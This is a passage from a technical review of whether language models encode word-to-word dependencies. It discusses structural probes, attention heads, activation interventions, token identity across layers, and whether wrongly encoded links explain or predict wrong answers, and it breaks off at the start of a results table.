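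The predictability of the linked words made little difference, so Diego-Simón and colleagues infer that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deep links. This seems to conflict with the drops in performance on scrambled sentences. A possible explanation is that a surprising word in an ordinary sentence still has related words around it, whereas scrambling removes them all.

Their most awkward finding for research on errors is that the probes often go wrong on sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", because "cat" stands next to the verb. If a probe attaches "moves" to "cat", the model may have made that mistake, or the probe may favour neighbouring words. The model's wrong answers may well also be more common on the long, deeply nested sentences where the probe fails, so a correlation between probe errors and wrong answers wouldn't show that one explains the other.

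### Attention heads as parsers

Researchers can look for links in attention weights without training anything. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads (unrelated to the grammatical head of a word). BERT-large has 24 layers with 16 heads each. In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) took the word that each word attends to most and checked whether the treebank links the two. For each relation, they reported the best head in the model and compared it with a rule that always picks the most common relative position, and with the best head in a BERT with random weights.

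| Relation | Best head in BERT-large (%) | Position rule (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" and its noun) | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Object and verb | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjective and noun | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Subject and verb | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adverbial clause and main verb | 26.6 | 10.2 | 13.3 |

Choosing the best of 384 heads inflates the score, but the random model's best head was chosen the same way and stayed below 23 per cent on every relation. So some heads do track objects or determiners. The adjective result is much weaker evidence, because adjectives nearly always come just before their nouns.

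No single head parses whole sentences. Htut and colleagues built a complete tree from each head's weights. Even with the correct root supplied, the best trees were only slightly better than a chain of neighbouring words built without that information. If BERT represents whole trees, as the structural probe suggests, it must divide the parsing among many heads or store the trees in a form that attention weights do not reveal.

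Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, argue that looking only for single links misses part of what attention heads do. In "He sat on the chair", the standard annotation links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". Some heads attend directly from "on" to "sat", a path of two links. In Llama 3 8B, the best head for these verb–preposition paths matched 69.5 per cent of them, while the best head for the verb–noun link matched 31.1 per cent. GPT-2 XL, Qwen3-8B and BERT-large showed the same pattern.

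Part of the advantage comes from prepositions standing right after their verbs. When adjacent pairs are excluded, Llama's figure for the two-step path falls to 48.8 per cent, while the single link stays at 31.4. For the similar path from a noun to the preposition of its modifier, as in "book of science", the figure falls from 82.9 to 41.5 per cent, below the 45.1 for the single link. Sashida and colleagues also acknowledge that a path in one annotation scheme can be a single link in another. For example, the scheme that Hewitt and Manning used places the preposition between the verb and the noun, so "sat" to "on" is a single link.

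They went further than Htut and colleagues by intervening on the heads. They tested the top 10 per cent of heads for the verb–noun link, the top 10 per cent for the verb–preposition path, and the two sets together. In each chosen head, they kept the weight on the first token, which tends to attract a lot of attention whatever it is, and spread the rest evenly over the other earlier tokens. In GPT-2 XL, accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences fell by 1.35 percentage points for the verb–noun heads, 4.81 for the verb–preposition path heads and 7.11 for both sets. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 4.70, 25.17 and 32.99 points. All these drops were larger than those from doing the same to equally many random heads.

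So the heads matter, but it is less clear that they matter because of the grammatical link. A head that attends from a preposition back to its verb may also carry other information about nearby words, and flattening the head destroys all of it. Flattening damaged last-word prediction much more than grammar, which suggests that the heads do carry such information.

### Changing the link and watching the output

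A more specific test alters only what the probe detects. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) did this with sentences that have two valid parses. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing verb can be "were" if she saw both fall, or "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause. If BERT uses the parse that the probe finds, changing that parse should change the verb BERT predicts.

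The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the sentence up to layer k and save the activations.
2. Choose one of the two parses and measure how far the probe's output is from it.
3. Adjust the activations, leaving the probe and the model alone, by small steps in the direction that reduces this error, until it stops falling.
4. Feed the altered activations through the remaining layers and read off the prediction.

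Elazar and colleagues deleted the information a probe relied on, so they could only learn whether the model needed it. Tucker and colleagues replaced one structure with another, which also let them predict which way the model's output would change.

Altering BERT-large's activations to change the parse that a distance probe detected also changed the model's predictions for missing words, in the way grammar requires. With the most flexible distance probe, a three-layer network, altering activations at layers 4 to 21 to fit the parse that calls for a plural verb made plural verbs more likely than altering them to fit the other parse. A second set of 60 sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", gave similar results. Damage to the activations alone would not shift the verb predictions in opposite directions for the two parses. Altering what a probe for depth in the parse tree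 detected had no consistent effect, although that probe also scored well.

The multi-layer probes produced more of the expected changes than the linear one. This complicates Hewitt and Liang's advice, because a probe that can memorise more may still find the features that the model uses. An intervention can test whether it does, while selectivity measures only how much the probe could have learned by itself.

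Tucker and colleagues then tested a BERT model trained further to answer questions. In one example, "smart women and rich men who were desperate" bribe a judge, and the question is who was desperate. The answer could be both groups or only the men. The probes recovered parse trees from this model just as well. But changing the parse had small and inconsistent effects on the answer, which depended more on the layer chosen than on the parse. Tucker and colleagues suggest that the model may not use the structure, but say they cannot prove it. The result is particularly relevant to errors because the probe found a clear link that the answer should depend on, yet altering that link hardly changed the answer. However, both readings of these questions are valid, so the experiment did not test whether a wrong parse causes a wrong answer.

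Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, applied a similar approach to meaning in four decoders of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters (two Qwen models, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 3). The models labelled each hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it or doing neither. For example, if the premise is that a company hired three new engineers, "The company hired new engineers" follows. Replacing "hired" with "did not hire" or "fired" produces a contradiction, the first by negation and the second by an antonym. The study examined whether the activations distinguish these two kinds of contradiction, even though they have the same label.

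The researchers built 300 pairs of original and altered hypotheses for each of six such operations. For each pair, they subtracted the original activation at the last token from the altered one, then found the four main directions of these differences for each operation. A linear classifier identified the operation from the differences along these directions with 84.8 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the model and component. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

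Some of that accuracy may come from surface wording. A classifier could recognize negated hypotheses by detecting the negation marker. The operations also correlate with the labels, since three always lead to contradiction and three to neutral. Aljaafari and colleagues ran controls for the labels, but they did not pair every operation with every label. At least one label also looks wrong, because "The company hired new staff" is labelled neutral even though it follows from the company hiring engineers.

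The causal test added an operation's average direction, or its main direction of variation, to the activations of unaltered examples and counted how often the answer changed to the operation's label. It also subtracted the direction from altered examples to restore the original answer. Steering changed answers in three of the four models. It had almost no effect in Gemma, although Gemma's activations separated the operations most sharply by one measure. So a classifier's ability to detect an operation is a poor guide to whether this kind of steering will work. The effects also shrank substantially when the additions were smaller, so the additions that worked may have pushed the activations further than ordinary text does.

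Steering a model along a direction can change its answer without showing what the direction represents. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) describes a set of directions in three language models that could be used to correct wrong judgements about arithmetic. On new examples, a probe on those directions predicted the model's answers perfectly but could not distinguish true from false better than chance. The same problem may arise with links between tokens. If altering the activation at "it" changes the answer from "the suitcase" to "the trophy", the intervention may have corrected the link, or it may have changed the answer directly.

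## How much of a final-layer activation still concerns its own token?

Probes and token replacement both rely on the assumption that the vector at the position of "it" represents "it". But every layer adds to that vector. If these additions outweigh the original word's contribution by the last layer, a link between the vector and "trophy" reveals little about how the model processes the pronoun.

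Dong and colleagues found that most tokens in BERT, GPT and LLaMA models "primarily retain their original semantic information" through the layers. Their explanation of wrong answers depends on this result, because it assumes that an error encoded at a token such as "it" is an error about that token.

However, "retain" could mean that someone can identify the token at a position from its vector, that this token influences the vector more than any other single token does, or that it influences the vector more than all the others combined. A vector can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

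### Working out which token it was

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never give a decoder the same final-layer activation at the last position, so in principle that activation loses no information about the prompt. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a smooth enough function of the model's weights that it must be zero either for all weights or only on a set of measure zero. It isn't zero for all weights, because some weights always separate the prompts, such as those that make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore fall outside the measure-zero set with probability 1, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The zero value vectors in the earlier two-token example are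 an exception that someone would have to build on purpose.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered input tokens from GPT-2's final-layer activations. Their program works from left to right. At each position, it searches for an embedding that reproduces the activation, given the tokens it has already found, and then picks a nearby token. With the most thorough settings, it recovered all ten tokens in 97.5 per cent of 200 web prompts. Common function words caused most of the failures, and the program recovered content words almost perfectly.

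But the theorem applies to the whole prompt. The activation at the final full stop identifies "trophy" just as surely as it identifies the full stop, so recovering a token from its own activation doesn't show that the activation concerns that token in particular. The search also runs the model up to 2,000 times per token, which no later layer could do.

### BERT and its own tokens

A simpler decoder better shows what is prominent in the vectors. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, trained a linear map from BERT's activations back to the input embeddings, using 408 examples with 21,723 tokens. They counted a token as identifiable if the map's output was closer to that token's embedding than to any other in the same text. In the last of the 12 layers, 93 per cent of tokens were identifiable, compared with about 2 per cent by guessing.

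Tokens were harder to identify in deeper layers, and the information about them changed form. A map trained on the first layer recovered fewer than 70 per cent of tokens when applied to the last two layers. The input embeddings also included each token's position, which may have helped the map, although Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3. Maps they trained to recover neighbouring tokens did much worse. This comparison supports Dong and colleagues better than the 93 per cent figure does, because it shows that a vector identifies its own token better than others.

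Brunner and colleagues nevertheless warn that a traceable token may not be enough to equate a vector with its word. They therefore also measured how sensitive each activation hⱼ is to a small change in each input embedding xᵢ, as a share of its sensitivity to all of them:

contribution of i to j = ‖∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂hⱼ/∂xₖ‖

The median contribution of a position's own token was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the last. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be about 1.7 per cent. After the last layer, a token's own share was around six times that, but the other tokens together contributed almost nine-tenths. In the last two layers, the token's own share was the largest single share for 70 per cent of tokens. A token can therefore be "primarily" present in the sense of contributing more than any other single token, while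 making up a small part of the total. These shares are only a rough guide, because gradients describe tiny changes to an embedding, not the replacement of a word.

BERT may also reconstruct a token's identity instead of preserving it. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same six-layer architecture on the same text to predict the next token, to fill in masked tokens as BERT does, or to translate. They then estimated how much information each layer's activations contained about the input token. The amount fell only slightly in the translation model, while in the masked model it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

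The recovery occurs because the masked model is trained to predict the correct token at selected positions, some of which contain a random word instead. At those positions, information about the random word declined through the layers while information about the correct word grew. So if a researcher replaces "trophy" with an odd word, BERT's final activation at that position may partly represent the word that fits the context.

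### The pull of the next token

Training pushes a decoder's final layer away from representing its own token and towards predicting the next one. In "it was", the final activation at "it" has to predict "was", so the identity of "it" is useful only as far as it helps that prediction. In Voita and colleagues' next-token model, information about the input token declined from layer to layer and did not recover in the top layers, while information about the next token increased.

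The pattern across layers is less regular in larger and newer decoders. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its activation in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The probes had to choose from the whole vocabulary, which is harder than choosing from the tokens in one sentence. Their accuracy started high in the early layers, reached its lowest point around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end.

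Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether wording still affected the vectors for whole sentences. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that reused most of its words but meant something else, as "The suitcase did not fit in the trophy" does for our example. At every depth, some sentences' vectors were closer to the distractor's than to the paraphrase's. Even the embedding models, which distinguished sentences with different names almost perfectly, did poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed. These failures were most common in the middle layers, where the probes were worst at identifying tokens. Wording can therefore still affect a vector when a linear probe can no longer identify the tokens.

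Indirect evidence suggests that deep layers could use more information about the original tokens than they receive. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (He, Liu et al., 2026) describes a 12-layer model whose last four layers compute attention values from each token's original embedding instead of its current activation. This change lowered validation loss from 0.854 to 0.845 bits per byte, and adding the usual context-dependent values back brought no further gain. A similar substitution in all twelve layers raised the loss to 0.872. The paper concludes that the accumulated updates dilute the original token. The gain is small, and it comes from models trained with the change, so it does not measure how much of a token an ordinary model keeps. But it does suggest that ordinary deep activations don't supply the token cleanly.

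### Names and words in several pieces

Dong and colleagues' claim concerns most tokens, but there is a large class of exceptions. For example, Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a meaning related to the word. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) examines what the activation at the last piece of such a word contains.

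One study trained linear probes on activations from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, using 428,000 tokens of general text. Each probe turned an activation into one score per vocabulary item (about 32,000 items for Llama 2 and 128,000 for Llama 3). Each layer had five probes, one each for the current token, the three before it and the one after it. For Llama 2, the main tests covered 5,063 factual prompts about named subjects and 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia.

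At the last token of a name or a split word, the probes' accuracy on both the current token and the ones before it fell rapidly. Feucht and colleagues place this drop at around layer 10 of 32. It was milder at the first and middle tokens of names. In general text the decline was gradual, while accuracy on the next token rose with depth. When a name was a single token, the probes still identified the token before it nearly every time, which suggests that the drop comes from merging several tokens into one unit.

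Feucht and colleagues argue that having too few names in the probes' training text does not explain the drop, because the first and middle tokens of the same names showed no comparable drop. The sequences in the names were also about as common in that text as the other test sequences.

"Erasure" here means that a linear probe can no longer read the token. The theorem about prompts still applies, so the information exists in some form. The word's meaning may also last longer than its spelling. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) describes two groups of attention heads in Llama-2-7b, one that copies exact tokens and one that copies meanings. The paper combines each group's weights into a matrix, and the two matrices separately extract a word's written form and its meaning from the same activation.

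The vector for "astern" can therefore stop representing that token without harm, as long as it now represents "northeastern". Similarly, the vector for "Wars" in "Star Wars" comes to represent the film instead of the word's ordinary meaning. Llama 2 answered all 5,063 of the factual prompts correctly, so a vector that no longer represents its own token does not indicate that the model is about to make a mistake.

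### Commas, articles and pronouns

Activations at function words can drift from their own token for a different reason. These words have little meaning of their own, and their activations can fill up with context. *When a Comma Holds More Context Than a Noun* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a toolkit called LLM-Microscope, which combines a token's activations from all layers and trains a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the result. Better reconstruction means the token carries more context. Across OPT, Phi and Llama models, reconstruction was best from punctuation and determiners, including articles, and nouns were among the worst.

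Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted such tokens from the input. These are the accuracies of Llama-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on BABILong, which hides facts in a long text:

| Tokens removed | MMLU (%) | BABILong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 38.8 |
| Articles | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Punctuation | 41.9 | 35.9 |
| Common function words | 36.5 | 33.1 |
| Only those GPT-4o judged safe to remove | 40.3 | 36.0 |

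The drops are weaker evidence than the reconstructions. Deleting function words can change what a question means, and text without commas differs from the text the model was trained on. Having GPT-4o choose the deletions reduces the first problem but not the second. But the reconstruction score pools all the layers, so it cannot show what remains in the last one.

Pronouns' activations probably behave more like those of articles than those of nouns. Cho and colleagues found that pronouns' activations vary more between sentences than those of specific words. In Voita and colleagues' next-token and translation models, frequent tokens changed more from layer to layer than rare ones. The activation at "it" has therefore probably moved further from its embedding than the activation at "trophy" has. This change is necessary because "it" alone gives almost no information about what did not fit.

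### Updates that work one position at a time

One line of work seems to support the idea that tokens keep their identity. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) splits each layer's update into two parts. The first is the best prediction that a simple map, fitted to similar activations, can make from the activation at that position alone. The second is the remainder. In transformers of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and in Mamba models, which have a different design, the full update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the predicted part.

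The vector can still contain information about other tokens, because the activation that goes into the map already contains context from earlier layers, and a map that handles one position at a time can carry that context forward. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the tokens with the most context tended to have the most nearly linear updates, although the correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.56 across models.

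The part that the map misses also affects the model's output. When Yoo replaced real activations with the map's predictions and ran the remaining layers, the output tended to change more where the map's error was larger. The average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.91 in the four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo does not equate the missed part with attention, but some of it could easily be information from other tokens.

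### Depending on a token without representing it

A measure based on shifts in activations, like the one Dong and colleagues use, can rank a token first without showing that it dominates. As an invented example, suppose that replacing "it" shifts a decoder's final activation at that position by 0.30, and replacing any one of the nine earlier tokens shifts it by 0.05. "It" has the largest effect of any single token, but the shifts from the other nine add up to 0.45. Separate shifts do not strictly add up, but the example matches the pattern of Brunner and colleagues' shares in BERT.

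In a decoder, replacing "it" with "they" changes the likely next word from "was" to "were", so the final activation should shift substantially even if it contains little besides that prediction. A large shift would therefore show that the activation depends on its own token, but not that it still represents that token's meaning.

The claim that tokens keep their original meaning is therefore better supported for BERT than for the final layers of GPT and LLaMA. Links between tokens are also harder to interpret in a decoder's final layer. Replacing "suitcase" may shift the activation at "it" because the model has linked the pronoun to the suitcase, or only because it now predicts a different next word. An earlier layer avoids some of this ambiguity, but Rizwan and colleagues' probes had the most trouble identifying the token in the middle layers, so those aren't a safe default either. A researcher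 would do better to test how well the token can still be read at each layer before interpreting a link there.

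## Do wrong answers come with wrongly encoded dependencies?

Dong and colleagues studied what part semantic dependencies play when a transformer answers questions. They changed the meaning of the input and analysed how the values at each token shifted, to see which words BERT, GPT and LLaMA models had linked.

A shift alone is neither correct nor incorrect. Someone has to compare it with the relations a competent reader would find in the sentence, and an encoded dependency is truthful if it matches one of them. For the trophy sentence, a test of this kind could go as follows:

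1. Ask the model what was too big, and note whether it answers "the trophy" or "the suitcase".
2. Replace each noun in turn and measure how far the activation at "it" moves.
3. Count the link as truthful if replacing "trophy" moves the activation further, and as incorrect if replacing "suitcase" does.
4. Repeat this for many sentences and check whether incorrect links occur mainly with wrong answers.

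The third step is the fragile one, because the choice of replacement words can change which noun appears to matter more.

Dong and colleagues report that models can encode truthful dependencies in their final-layer activations. In their summary for general readers, they make the stronger claim that the models "do a good job" of this. They also report that wrong answers often occur because some tokens encode incorrect dependencies. This explanation depends on the first finding, because a model that encoded incorrect dependencies in every sentence would do so whether its answer was right or wrong.

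"Truthful" needs a narrower meaning for GPT and LLaMA than for BERT. GPT and LLaMA are decoders, so their activation at "it" cannot depend on "big", which comes later. Testing that link would therefore show a fault in every sentence, including those the model answers correctly. A fair test would cover only links from a word to earlier words.

A model can also give a wrong answer even when it encodes the relevant relationship correctly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes language models that encode which of two things causes the other but fail to express it in their yes/no answers.

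### What "stem from" adds

If incorrect links do occur mainly with wrong answers, the two are correlated. Saying that the mistakes "stem from" the links adds the claim that the model would have answered correctly if the link had been correct and everything else had stayed the same.

Token replacement shows that a noun affects the activation at "it", but not that this activation affects the answer. Even if replacing the noun also changes the answer, the effect may bypass that activation, because later positions can attend to the noun directly. To test whether the activation matters, a researcher would have to change the activation without changing the words.

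Even a successful test of that kind would not show where the model's ordinary mistakes begin. An artificial change to "it" might flip the answer even if those mistakes usually begin elsewhere. Hu and colleagues caution against treating a model's sensitivity to a local intervention as a complete explanation of its natural failures.

A small study of GPT-2 shows how easily a strong association can mislead. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Nasermoghadasi (2026) tested the smallest GPT-2 on 300 prompts in which the model has to work out who receives something. For example, "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the map to" should continue with "Anna". The model was right on 79.7 per cent of the prompts. Nasermoghadasi then split its layer-8 activations into 24,576 features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation by the few features active in it. Of these,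 146 differed significantly between failed and successful trials.

The feature most strongly associated with failure is labeled "cryptographic keys" in a public catalogue and is almost inactive except on certain prompts. It may therefore mark a type of prompt on which GPT-2 tends to fail, without contributing to the failure. Similarly, if incorrect links are typical of difficult sentences, they could accompany wrong answers without contributing to them.

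*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 open-weight models and found that syntactic features extracted with probes failed to predict the results of targeted syntax tests. This does not contradict Dong and colleagues, because probe scores may fail to identify the better models even if, within one model, wrongly encoded links go with wrong answers. Dong and colleagues also studied links of meaning rather than grammar. But the result does count against assuming that whatever a probe finds in the activations will show up in behaviour.

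### Which final-layer activations can affect the answer

Dong and colleagues place the truthful dependencies in the final layer, but they don't name a layer when they discuss mistakes. If the incorrect dependencies are also in the final layer, the transformer's design alone means that many of them cannot have caused the answer.

Suppose a decoder with 32 layers reads the trophy sentence and then the question "What was too big?" The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a decoder's self-attention computes its queries, keys and values from the previous layer's outputs, so no position attends to the outputs of layer 32. The final-layer activation at "it" can therefore only be used to predict the next token. The prompt already contains that token, "was", so the prediction is discarded.

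If a researcher set the final-layer activation at "it" to zero, the answer would not change. Doing this at layer 31 could change the answer, because the last position can still attend to "it" in layer 32. A wrong link at "it" can therefore cause a wrong answer in a decoder only if the link is present at layer 31 or earlier and attention carries it to a later position.

The last position of the prompt is different because the answer comes from its final-layer activation, so a dependency there does bear on the answer. But if the model is about to write "suitcase" and someone replaces that word in the prompt with "drawer", the model will probably write "drawer" instead, and the activation has to change for that to happen. A strong dependence on "suitcase" at this position might therefore show only that the model answered "suitcase".

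Text that the model generates itself is also an exception. Suppose a model reasons in writing before it answers, and its reasoning includes "it refers to the suitcase". The final-layer activation that produced "suitcase" affects everything after it, because each generated token becomes input for later ones. But a wrong link in the final layer can influence later text only if it changes which token the model generates. One choice from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens carries at most 17 bits of information, whereas the activation has thousands of entries.

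BERT's output can draw on many more final-layer activations. To answer a question about a passage, Devlin and colleagues train a start vector S and an end vector E along with the rest of the model. If Tᵢ is the final-layer activation at word i, the probability that the answer starts there is:

P(start at i) = exp(S · Tᵢ) / Σₖ exp(S · Tₖ)

The sum covers all the words in the passage, and E gives the probabilities for the end of the answer in the same way. The calculation therefore uses every final-layer activation in the passage, so a wrongly encoded dependency in any of them can directly affect the answer.

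However, it matters which word has the wrong link. Suppose the start scores are 2.0 for "trophy", 2.5 for "suitcase" and 0.5 for "it" (invented numbers), and ignore the other words. The probabilities are then about 0.35, 0.57 and 0.08, so BERT wrongly starts its answer at "suitcase". Changing the final activation at "it" so that its score fell to −1.5 would make the probabilities 0.37, 0.62 and 0.01. "Suitcase" would still be 1.65 times as likely as "trophy", because that ratio depends only on the scores of the two nouns.

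A wrong link in the final activation at "it" can thus make BERT's answer start or end at "it", but it cannot change which of the two nouns scores higher. A wrong link in the final activation at "suitcase" can change this, because encoding there that the suitcase was too big may directly raise the score of "suitcase". When looking for the cause of a mistake in BERT's last layer, it is therefore better to examine the possible answer words than the pronoun.

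In other tasks, BERT computes its output from fewer activations. It classifies a text using the final activation of one special token that Devlin and colleagues put in front of the text, and it predicts a masked word using the final activation at that word's position.

| Model and task | Final-layer activations used for the answer | Can a wrong link in the final activation at "it" change the answer? |
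|---|---|---|
| Decoder, question after the passage | Last position of the prompt, then each token of the answer as the model writes it | No |
| BERT, answer chosen from the passage | Every word in the passage | Only by making "it" a more or less likely start or end |
| BERT, classification | The special token at the front | No |
| BERT, masked word | The masked position | Only if "it" is masked |

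All of this applies only to the last layer. A wrong link at "it" in an earlier layer can spread to the nouns, the special token or the last position and affect the answer in any of these tasks.

### A trace of an earlier fault

In a decoder, then, a wrong link in the final activation at "it" cannot cause the wrong answer to a later question. The two may still occur together, because an earlier mistake can cause both. Suppose that at layer 10, "it" takes in too much information from "suitcase". At layer 15, the question's tokens read from "it" and pass the mistake on to the last position, which produces the wrong answer. Each layer adds to the activation at "it" without erasing what was already there, so the mistake may still be present at layer 32, the final layer, where a researcher finds it.

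The final-layer link would then be an imperfect trace of the fault. If layers 20 to 32 corrected the link at "it", the trace would disappear even though the answer was still wrong. The answer might also be right despite a trace, if the link went wrong only at layer 25.

Lepori and colleagues provide evidence that such changes in late layers come too late to affect the answer. They asked Gemma 2 9B, a decoder, yes/no questions that depended on the meaning of an earlier word, such as whether a "bank" was a geographical feature. Later tokens attended to that word most in the middle layers. From around layer 20, about halfway through the model, the activation at the last position predicted the model's answer. When the model answered wrongly, the activation at the earlier word reflected its context less well, which is consistent with a fault that begins before the answer forms.

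In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) use noisy text to distinguish where a fault begins from where it becomes visible. They gave models clean inputs and versions with typos, scanning errors or words replaced by others that sound the same. They averaged each layer's activations over all positions, then measured the cosine distance between the clean and noisy averages at every layer. For examples that a model answered correctly only when the text was clean, they also copied one layer's clean activations into the noisy run.

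In Phi-3.5, which has 32 layers, this repair worked best at layers 1 to 8. But at those layers, the noisy activations were about as far from the clean ones in examples the model got wrong as in those it still got right. For most kinds of noise, the distances in the two groups did not differ noticeably until after layer 14. The difference was greatest at layers 28 to 32, at roughly half a standard deviation. Even there the two groups overlapped heavily, and Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the distance at the final layer alone predicts failure only weakly.

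We would expect this pattern if final-layer differences are traces, but the evidence is indirect. A typo damages the input, whereas the model in the trophy example reads every word correctly and links two of them wrongly. Averaging over positions also hides which token carried the fault. The repair experiment on Phi-3.5 used only 50 pairs of texts, and the repair method failed a reliability check on three of the five main models.

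The late layers also have some causal role. In the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the check, copying clean activations into the first third of the layers repaired about 73 per cent of failures, and copying them into the last third repaired 42 per cent. Copying in random values repaired only about 20 per cent, so the act of copying does not fully explain the repairs in the last third. A fault that begins in the early layers can therefore sometimes be corrected in the late ones, at least when the repair is not limited to a position that later computation doesn't use.

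For a decoder, the most defensible version of Dong and colleagues' claim is that wrong answers often come with wrongly encoded dependencies, and that both may have the same cause in an earlier layer. A researcher could look for that cause by measuring the dependency at each layer and checking whether it was already wrong when later tokens read from it.

### Why the same weights produce right and wrong links

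Dong and colleagues found that the same parameters can encode a correct dependency in one context and an incorrect one in another. So even if incorrect dependencies did cause wrong answers, it would be difficult to fix them by changing or deleting the parameters responsible. The researchers write that the solution is "not as simple as pruning some parameters", where pruning means removing them from the model.

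A model uses the same weights for every sentence, so any weights that produce a wrong link are also used in sentences where the links are right. The important finding is that those weights can also produce the right links.

The same attention head can produce both correct and wrong links. Suppose a head in a decoder always attends from a pronoun to the nearest earlier noun. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too small", the head correctly links "it" to "suitcase". If the sentence ends in "big" instead, the head makes the same link, which is now wrong. Removing the head would remove the correct link as well as the wrong one.

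What happens to the answers depends on the rest of the model. Let a positive total mean that the model answers "suitcase" and a negative one that it answers "trophy". The head contributes 1, and everything else contributes −0.5, perhaps because it favours the subject of the sentence:

| Ending | Correct answer | Total with the head | Total without the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "small" | suitcase | 0.5 (right) | −0.5 (wrong) |
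| "big" | trophy | 0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (right) |

Deleting the head corrects one answer but makes the other wrong. Weakening or strengthening it does no better, because the two totals are equal at any strength.

Changing the head's strength can make both answers right if the rest of the model responds to the adjective. Suppose the rest of the model contributes −0.2 when the sentence ends in "small" and −0.8 when it ends in "big". With the head at full strength, the totals are 0.8 and 0.2, so the model answers "suitcase" both times. At half strength, the totals are 0.3 and −0.3, and both answers are right. Any contribution from the head between 0.2 and 0.8 would work. But if the rest of the model contributes −1.2 and −1.8 for another pair of sentences, the head would need to contribute between 1.2 and 1.8, so no single strength suits both pairs.

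The finding means that a wrong link is a poor guide to which weights to delete, since a head may look faulty in the sentences a researcher has chosen but be useful in many others. Changing weights may still correct a link, because further training can adjust many weights at once, including those that would let the head respond to context.

Real heads can be less rigid than this one. A head's weights are fixed, but its queries and keys come from activations that may already contain information about the rest of the sentence. A wrong link may therefore originate in the activations a head receives, in which case changing the head's weights would not address the cause.

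Changing the activations in a single run avoids the trade-off between sentences, because the weights stay the same and the model processes every other sentence as before.

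## Can dependencies predict which answers will be wrong?

Dependencies could help predict wrong answers even if they don't cause them. If wrong answers tend to come with weak or wrong dependencies, a program could read a model's activations and flag doubtful answers before anyone relies on them. Prediction is also a harder test than finding a correlation, because the researcher has to choose a rule first and then apply it to answers that weren't used to make it.

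Studies of this kind usually report the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The obvious baseline for any measure of dependency is the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, because the model already computes this when it answers.

### Attention to the words that constrain the answer

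Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat a factual question as a set of constraints. A request for a book that Ernest Hemingway wrote and that came out between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author and the dates, and an answer that breaks either is wrong. They then measure how much the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins, takes in from the tokens that state each constraint. For one attention head, the contribution of a constraint token c to the last position T is:

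contribution of c to T = (attention weight from T to c) × x_c W_V W_O

Here x_c is the activation at c after the previous layer, and W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices. The contribution is a vector, and its size is its norm (length), which can differ a lot from the attention weight. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 3 gives one of length 0.3.

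When a constraint spans several tokens, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the largest value across those tokens, because the last token is not always the informative one. In the name of the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., for example, the model attended mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

Their finding about basketball players' years of birth rests on this norm, added up over the layers. Their predictor, SAT Probe, uses the simpler attention weights:

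P(constraint satisfied) = σ(w · A + b)

The vector A contains the attention weight from the last position to the constraint for every head in every layer. It has 1,024 entries for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,600 for the 13-billion model and 5,120 for the 70-billion model. Training sets the coefficients w and the constant b, and σ turns the total into a probability. If a question has several constraints, the probe multiplies their probabilities. A version that uses norms instead of attention weights scored about the same.

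The tests used ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts. Seven datasets have one constraint per question and three have two. The researchers trained the probe on one part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, with ten random splits. These are the AUCs for the largest model on the single-constraint questions:

| Question | Attention | Confidence | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
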